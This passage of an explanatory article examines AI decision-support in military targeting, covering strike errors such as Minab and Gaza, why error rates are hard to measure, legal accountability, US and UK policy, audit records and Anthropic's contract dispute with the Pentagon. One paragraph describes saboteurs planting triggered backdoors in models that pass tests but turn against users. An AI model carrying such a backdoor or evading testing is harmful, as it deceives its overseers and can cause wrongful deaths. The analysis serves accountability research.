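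Outdated location data caused errors in the strikes themselves. A third system, Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a marked man entered his home. According to the officers, hours could pass between the alert and the bombing, and sometimes the man had left by then while his family was still inside. This could happen even when Lavender had been right about the man. The officers could have reduced these errors by checking again just before the strike that he was home.

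The officers also described a disagreement about how many civilian deaths were acceptable. Better data could not resolve this question of values, even if it let Lavender identify every militant correctly. The officers said that in the first weeks the army permitted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians in an attack on a junior militant, and of more than 100 for some senior commanders. The military denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes, and said it judges proportionality for each strike. If the officers are right, a fixed allowance replaced part of the judgement at the assessment and approval steps.

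### Why are good results so hard to find?

Minab and Gaza don't show how often decision-support systems cause mistakes, because nobody has published a representative sample of the decisions made with these systems. InfoCom reports that the Pentagon described the Iran campaign mainly through numbers, such as 13,000 targets hit in the first weeks. That figure doesn't measure how many of the targets US forces identified correctly.

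Suppose that staff working without AI would have chosen the wrong building for 1 per cent of 13,000 targets, and staff working with it for 0.5 per cent. The software would have prevented 65 wrong strikes, but another 65 would still have happened, any of which could have become as notorious as Minab. If the percentages were the other way round, the software would have caused 65 extra wrong strikes, and the best-known wrong strike might look the same. One disaster can reveal a weakness in a system, but it isn't enough to determine whether the system reduced or increased the number of wrong strikes.

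Successful cases leave little evidence. If software flags a school and planners remove it from the target list, journalists have no strike site to investigate, and the record of the decision stays classified. The anomalies that Palantir's new tools reportedly caught are similarly hard to assess, because the unnamed source who mentioned them didn't say whether they were as serious as a building full of children or as minor as a wrong postcode. A correct strike on a command post is only slightly easier to document, because armed forces seldom say whether AI helped to find the target.

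In February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Centcom's chief technology officer said that machine learning had helped to identify them. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, calls this the first public US statement of its kind about individual strikes. Centcom listed rocket launchers and command centres among the targets, while Iraq's government said that the strikes had also hit civilian sites. Although the use of AI was confirmed, outsiders could not check how accurately the system had labelled targets.

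Many failures also go unrecorded. A man wrongly marked as a militant may enter the army's records as a dead militant, and a destroyed building may keep the label that made it a target. Minab received attention because so many children died in what was visibly a school. An error that killed two adults in a walled compound might never reach a newspaper. The published cases therefore probably overrepresent the worst mistakes and underrepresent ordinary mistakes and successes, so they don't show whether the error rate is high or low.

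Civilian deaths don't reliably show how often a system gave bad advice either. In October, Rep. Crow's office (2026) and other lawmakers wrote to the defence secretary about an explosion at a wedding in Kuhestak, Iran, that killed five people. Their letter cites a Washington Post report that the US probably caused the explosion when one of six weapons aimed at a communications complex missed. If so, the target may have been labelled correctly, and the failure came during the strike.

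Some performance figures are public, but they measure a narrower task. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent. A Ukrainian quoted in the paper said that automatic targeting found fewer than half of the targets because the rest were camouflaged, which is deception at the first step. The image models have probably improved since those tests. But even a perfect image model might not have prevented the Minab strike. It would have needed a recent picture, and someone would have had to compare the result with the old label.

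A fair comparison would require investigators to assess a random sample of targets, including those that planners rejected, without relying on the original labels. It would also require similar cases handled without the software, because people make these mistakes without AI too. NATO mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and in 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after a misidentification. Armed forces hold most of the records needed for such a study, and the Pentagon has not yet released even its report on Minab.

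## Who is accountable, and what human oversight is required?

If a commander bombs a walled building on a system's advice and it turns out to be a school, the commander, the commander's superiors, the state and the company that supplied the software may each have to answer for it. The software can't be held accountable. The Pentagon told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself".

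### The person who approved the strike

A criminal court would ask what the commander knew and intended. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack at a civilian building, or to launch an attack knowing it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. A mistake of fact is a defence if it means the commander lacked the necessary intent or knowledge. A commander who honestly mistook the school for a command post did not intend to attack a civilian building, so a conviction under the statute would be unlikely even if the mistake was careless. Some other rules have a lower threshold. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as sufficient, and US military law can punish a service member for neglecting a duty.

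AI makes an honest mistake easier to claim and harder to disprove, because the officer can point to a screen that displayed "command post". The ICTY committee that reviewed the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade thought the aircrew should bear no responsibility, since others had given them the wrong target. It also thought it inappropriate to blame senior leaders, because another agency had given them wrong information. The same reasoning could clear most people who follow a system's bad advice in good faith.

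Recklessness requires awareness of a risk. If a display shows 85 per cent confidence and a log records it, prosecutors can prove that the commander knew about the remaining doubt, which they can't do if the display shows only a label. An armed force could therefore protect its officers by hiding uncertainty from them, even though verification depends on seeing it. Investigators could weaken the incentive to do this by asking why an officer never looked up a system's known error rate. They should also accept that acting on 85 per cent confidence is not reckless in itself, since the law allows some doubt.

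### The superior

Under Article 86 of Additional Protocol I, superiors are responsible if they failed to take feasible steps to prevent or punish a subordinate's violation when they knew, or had information that should have led them to conclude, that the subordinate was breaking the law or about to do so. The Rome Statute's test for military commanders is whether they knew or should have known.

Both tests assume a subordinate who commits a violation. Software is not a subordinate in this sense, and an officer who made an honest mistake because of its output may have committed no crime that the superior could have prevented or punished.

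Superiors, however, have their own duties. Article 57 applies to everyone who plans or decides on an attack, which could include a general who allows 20 seconds per target. One wrong label may surprise everybody, but superiors who have received ten reports of the same error and changed nothing can hardly claim that they lacked the information. They only get that information if somebody records the errors and reports them up the chain of command.

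### The state

Under Article 91 of the Protocol, a state is responsible for all acts of its armed forces and must pay compensation where the case demands it. Customary law contains the same basic rule, so the rule also binds the United States. A state is responsible if its armed forces broke a rule, for example by skipping a feasible check, even if nobody proves that a particular officer had a guilty mind.

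State responsibility suits AI-assisted errors, which often have many contributors. Suppose a clerk left an old label in a database, an analyst spent too little time on the file, a lawyer relied on the label and a commander relied on all three. Each may have fallen slightly short without committing a crime, but the state is responsible for what they did together.

Human Rights Watch argues that armed forces can't use lack of time as an excuse for not checking when they created the time pressure by choosing a faster, AI-enabled method. This argument is persuasive for the opening day of a planned air campaign, but less so when an enemy is about to fire, because the defender did not choose the speed of the attack.

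State responsibility is much harder to enforce than to establish. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states accept its jurisdiction, and national courts usually grant foreign states immunity for military acts. After the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six managers. In negotiations, the United States agreed to pay China $28 million for the embassy and $4.5 million to the victims' families. Families whose government has less influence may get nothing. If the mistake was reasonable and the state took every feasible precaution, there was no breach and the state owes no compensation under this rule.

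### The supplier

A company's staff could in theory be guilty of assisting a war crime. The Rome Statute generally requires them to have helped "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, while other tribunals have required only that they knew their help would assist it. Selling general software for analysing intelligence would rarely meet either test.

A civil claim faces different obstacles. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a US Marine helicopter pilot had drowned behind an escape hatch that opened outwards, and his family sued the manufacturer. The Supreme Court held that a military supplier can avoid liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned of any dangers it knew about and the government didn't.

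It is unclear how a court would apply the first condition to a language model. The government can approve a drawing of a hatch, but nobody writes a precise specification for every answer a model might give. The supplier may also update the model after approval, while the armed force supplies the data. After Minab, Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data, which shows how a contract can divide responsibility for a system that users experience as one product.

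Human Rights Watch also cites the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which companies should avoid contributing to abuses and take extra care in conflicts. The principles are not binding law, so victims cannot sue under them.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" for machines that learn. He argued that if nobody can predict or control what such a machine does, it seems unfair to blame anyone for it. Human Rights Watch makes the more practical argument that opaque software, secret contracts and classified use hamper victims who seek a remedy.

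Sabotage is one of the hardest cases. In the policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe models that a saboteur has altered to behave normally in tests but act against their users when a certain trigger appears. If such a model caused a wrongful strike, the saboteur would be to blame but might be out of reach, and the commander and the supplier might both have taken reasonable care.

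The usual reply is that existing duties cover these cases. A commander must verify a target whatever tool proposed it, and choosing to rely on a system that nobody can check is a human decision. The state remains responsible for its forces. This reply is stronger for decision support than for autonomous weapons, because a particular person approved the strike.

The reply shows that somebody nearly always had a duty, but not that anyone could prove a breach. It also does not address careless mistakes, which international criminal law seldom punished even before AI. AI could make that weakness matter more by replacing clear personal choices with a series of small omissions.

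Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose making one person in the chain of command accountable for each engagement in which AI helped to generate targets. That would stop everyone involved from shifting responsibility to someone else. But if that person has neither the time nor the authority to challenge the system, their role is mainly to take the blame.

They also want operators to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage of targeting. At ten minutes for each of the seven steps used earlier, reviewing 1,000 targets would take about 1,170 staff hours, or one day's work for nearly 100 people on 12-hour shifts. That is a lot of staff time, but a force that plans to hit 1,000 targets in a day could manage it.

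### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on autonomy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Its definition of an autonomous weapon, quoted in DefenseScoop (2023), is close to the Red Cross definition. Whether a weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous, its design must leave the people who command and operate it "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when to use force. Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

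The directive does not ban any particular weapon, as Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, told Breaking Defense (2023). It also does not require a person to approve each strike. The Pentagon therefore went beyond the text when it told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop".

"Appropriate" allows for different situations. A ship's defences against incoming missiles may have only seconds to respond, while planners targeting a building may have days. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the legal and accountability risks. Campaigners prefer "meaningful human control", which sounds stricter but also needs a definition. Human Rights Watch now says that, for decision support, meaningful human control should include limiting speed and scale to what users can mentally handle.

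The directive governs weapons, so it does not cover decision-support systems. Maven can recommend a building as a target, but people then enter the coordinates into a missile that flies where they send it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways think this exclusion rests on a flawed assumption that advisory software leaves human judgement intact. Under the exclusion, an image model that selects targets aboard a single drone may need senior approval, while the same model can supply thousands of recommendations to a headquarters without triggering the directive. The Pentagon's testing rules may still apply to the model used at headquarters.

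A 2021 department memo also sets out six principles for responsible AI. These do cover advisory tools, and they call for oversight, verification and real-time monitoring, among other things. But a memo is weaker than a department instruction, as Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's October review, told KJZZ. Four of the ten project officials GAO surveyed said their project's requirements were not aligned with the principles. The working council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still had no formal charter, according to UA.News' *GAO* (2026).

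### The April doctrine and the September deadline

The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, covers the process in which these systems give advice. According to The Straits Times, it anticipates AI that initiates actions under human monitoring, and also says that future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but does not supply them.

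These passages appear in a chapter on the future of targeting, so they don't show that US forces now let AI initiate strikes. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* quotes a Pentagon official as saying that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Outsiders can't check how the doctrine defines such decisions, because the latest public version dates from 2018.

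In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Trump Signs NSPM-11* (2026) dates the memorandum to 5 June, which would put the deadline at about 3 September. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion article written that week, noted that the memorandum also called for the chain of command to stay intact. By early December, news coverage had not reported a revised directive. The department may have revised the policy quietly, as it did the targeting doctrine. Until a new text appears, outsiders cannot tell whether it covers decision support.

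### British policy and the international texts

British policy is broader. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 AI policy requires clear human responsibility for the outcomes of AI systems and defined means of control throughout each system's life. The ministry also opposes weapons that operate without meaningful human involvement suited to the context. A 2024 directive on dependable AI applies these principles across defence, including to advisory software, and requires senior officers who are accountable for responsible use.

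This is an advantage in principle, but British forces are under the same pressure to act faster. In 2025 they tested ASGARD, a prototype targeting system, in Estonia. The government promoted it as cutting targeting time from hours or days to minutes. Human Rights Watch cites reports that a person still approves decisions but that officials have not ruled out more autonomy. The policy does not specify how much time an officer needs for a proper check.

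Most international efforts at regulation have focused on autonomous weapons. A conference on the UN's conventional weapons treaty ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to keep talking for two more years. Nearly 100 countries had pushed to adopt binding rules quickly, but the treaty works by consensus, and the United States, Israel and Russia objected, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) reports that a group of government experts had already agreed on what an instrument might contain, but not on whether it would be binding. Even a binding instrument would probably not cover software that only advises.

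The ICRC wants states to draft binding rules within a year, ban autonomous attacks on people and limit other uses to military objectives. For advisory software, it relies more on existing law and on users checking outputs against other sources.

Two other efforts do cover decision support. UN General Assembly resolution 80/58, adopted in December 2025, led to talks in June 2026 on military AI in general. The REAIM summits on responsible military AI produced a call to action in 2023 and a "blueprint for action" in 2024. At a third summit, in Spain in February 2026, 35 countries endorsed principles, but the United States and China did not. None of these texts is binding. Human Rights Watch objects that their broad language of "responsibility" can obscure states' existing legal duties.

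Human Rights Watch proposes an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until systems are reliable, explainable and traceable. This would prevent errors that AI causes, but it could also remove tools that catch human errors, and nobody has published the error rates needed to compare the two. Human Rights Watch also cites 2026 work by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, on procurement as an earlier stage at which states must secure commitments to responsible AI. A buyer can demand access to logs before signing a contract, when it has the most influence over the supplier.

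### Do weapons reviews reach advisory software?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States is not bound by this article, but its own policy requires legal reviews of weapons.

Software that labels buildings is not a weapon in the ordinary sense. A state could argue that it resembles a map or a telephone, which commanders also use to plan attacks and which no lawyer reviews as a weapon. The counter-argument is that if a headquarters attacks whatever a system ranks highest, the system is part of how the headquarters fights, and is therefore a "means or method" of warfare. Rosen and Anderson-Samways take this view and want legal reviews of decision-support systems to be mandatory.

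The case for reviewing software according to its use is stronger. A tool that proposes people or buildings to attack needs this review, even if it runs on the same language model as a tool that predicts engine failures, which does not. The review would need to cover the targeting tool's error rates for schools and hospitals, the conditions in which it fails and the checks that users must make. It would also have to be repeated after a major update, or when forces move the tool to a front where the presence of antennas indicates something different.

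US policy is moving towards faster reviews. A September 2026 memo from Defense Secretary Hegseth requires legal reviews of anti-drone weapons within ten days of lawyers receiving the necessary information. Systems that aren't weapons, such as passive sensors, will not face extensive review, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* (2026). The memo doesn't cover targeting software, but if the department applied the same distinction between weapons and other systems there, advisory tools would not face extensive review either.

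### What would an auditable record contain?

Whichever party investigators look at, they need to know what the system received, what it displayed and what people did with it. A useful record of the strike on the walled building would contain at least these items:

| Item | Question it could answer |
|---|---|
| The original evidence, with dates and sources | Did both reports come from one informant, and how old was his information? |
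| The model's version, settings and instructions | Did an update or a leading question affect the label? |
| Each search and the documents it returned | Was the school record in the database but missing from the results? |
| Every output, including confidence figures and discarded options | Did a later summary drop a doubt that the system had reported? |
| What each reviewer opened, changed and approved, with times | Did anyone look at evidence beyond the label? |
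| The commander's reasons, written before the strike | Did the commander weigh the expected civilian harm? |
| Findings after the strike, and earlier reported errors | Did superiors already know about this kind of mistake? |

Pentagon rules that took effect in September 2026 require teams writing software with AI to record the models, versions and significant datasets involved, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The rules don't apply to targeting decisions, but they suggest that such records are practical.

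Rosen and Anderson-Samways would also keep the model's written reasoning. It is worth storing, but it may leave out what actually influenced the answer. Investigators would learn more by rerunning the same version many times, with and without the second informant report, and comparing the results. They can do this only if someone kept that version after the supplier replaced it.

Timestamps are better evidence of poor review than of good review. An officer who approves a recommendation after 12 seconds can't have read a long file, but an approval after ten minutes doesn't prove that the officer read it carefully. The record should also include rejected recommendations, because a file that holds only strikes can't show how often people refused. An office outside the unit should hold a copy, so that nobody involved in a strike can alter the evidence about it.

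### Who would examine the records?

The Pentagon's 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm included a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence for analysis and training, which federal law requires the department to operate. In May 2026, according to Military Times, the department's inspector general found that staff had left or moved to other work, funding for a platform that managed data on civilian harm had ended, and a senior steering committee had stopped meeting. Better logs would be of little use without people to analyse them.

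Witnesses discussed this problem in September 2026 at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She wanted tests to include realistic time pressure and check whether operators can interrupt a system. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, asked lawmakers to consider how a system fails and whether anyone can audit it afterwards, rather than only how autonomous it is. He warned that small changes in the input to a statistical system can greatly change its output.

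The commission opened with a story that favours human judgement. In Kirkuk in 2004 a US squad leader, Nick Ellison, met two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He saw panic in one man's face and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. But an officer approving a building as a target on a screen may have no cue comparable to the man's face.

Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that the Pentagon's annual reports on civilian casualties, which Section 1057 of a defence law requires, should state whether AI was involved. This would be a simple first step, but the figures would be easy to misread. Suppose forces used AI in 900 of their 1,000 strikes in a year, and AI was involved in 30 of the 40 incidents that harmed civilians. Most incidents would involve AI, but the rate would be about 3 per cent for strikes with AI and 10 per cent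 for strikes without it. Even this comparison could mislead if the strikes without AI were harder.

Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, asked for missing review data on whether AI-assisted strikes hit the intended targets and whether errors contributed to civilian deaths. He also cautioned against blaming AI for every problem. If commanders have decided to accept a certain level of civilian harm and a system works within that limit, the harm reflects their decision and they should answer for it.

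### Can a supplier set limits?

A supplier can also try to restrict how an armed force uses its product. Anthropic, which had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on "all lawful uses". In March 2026 it labelled the company a supply chain risk, which bars contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work.

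The Pentagon argues that a supplier should not be able to block lawful military functions. An appeals court accepted that the government had reason to fear Anthropic might change Claude to prevent uses the Pentagon believed its contract authorised. Anthropic argues that current AI is too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that the military makes operational decisions and says the company's two exceptions concern broad areas of use, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* (2026).

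Courts have ruled differently on the two designations, which rest on different laws. On 27 August a federal court in California struck down one because the law behind it covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, reasoning that the second law doesn't require a bad motive (The National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, 2026). The dissenting judge warned that this reading would let the government blacklist any contractor that enforces restrictions the government dislikes. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed it on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). On 20 November the full court had not yet decided whether to take the case, but Morse thought it probably would (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed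 Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

Neither of Anthropic's limits would have covered a recommendation to bomb the walled building, because a person would still have approved the strike. A supplier could write a narrower limit, such as requiring a recent image before the software proposes a building as a target. But a company can't see most classified operations, and it answers to its owners rather than to voters. Congress could impose the same requirement on every supplier and on the armed forces.
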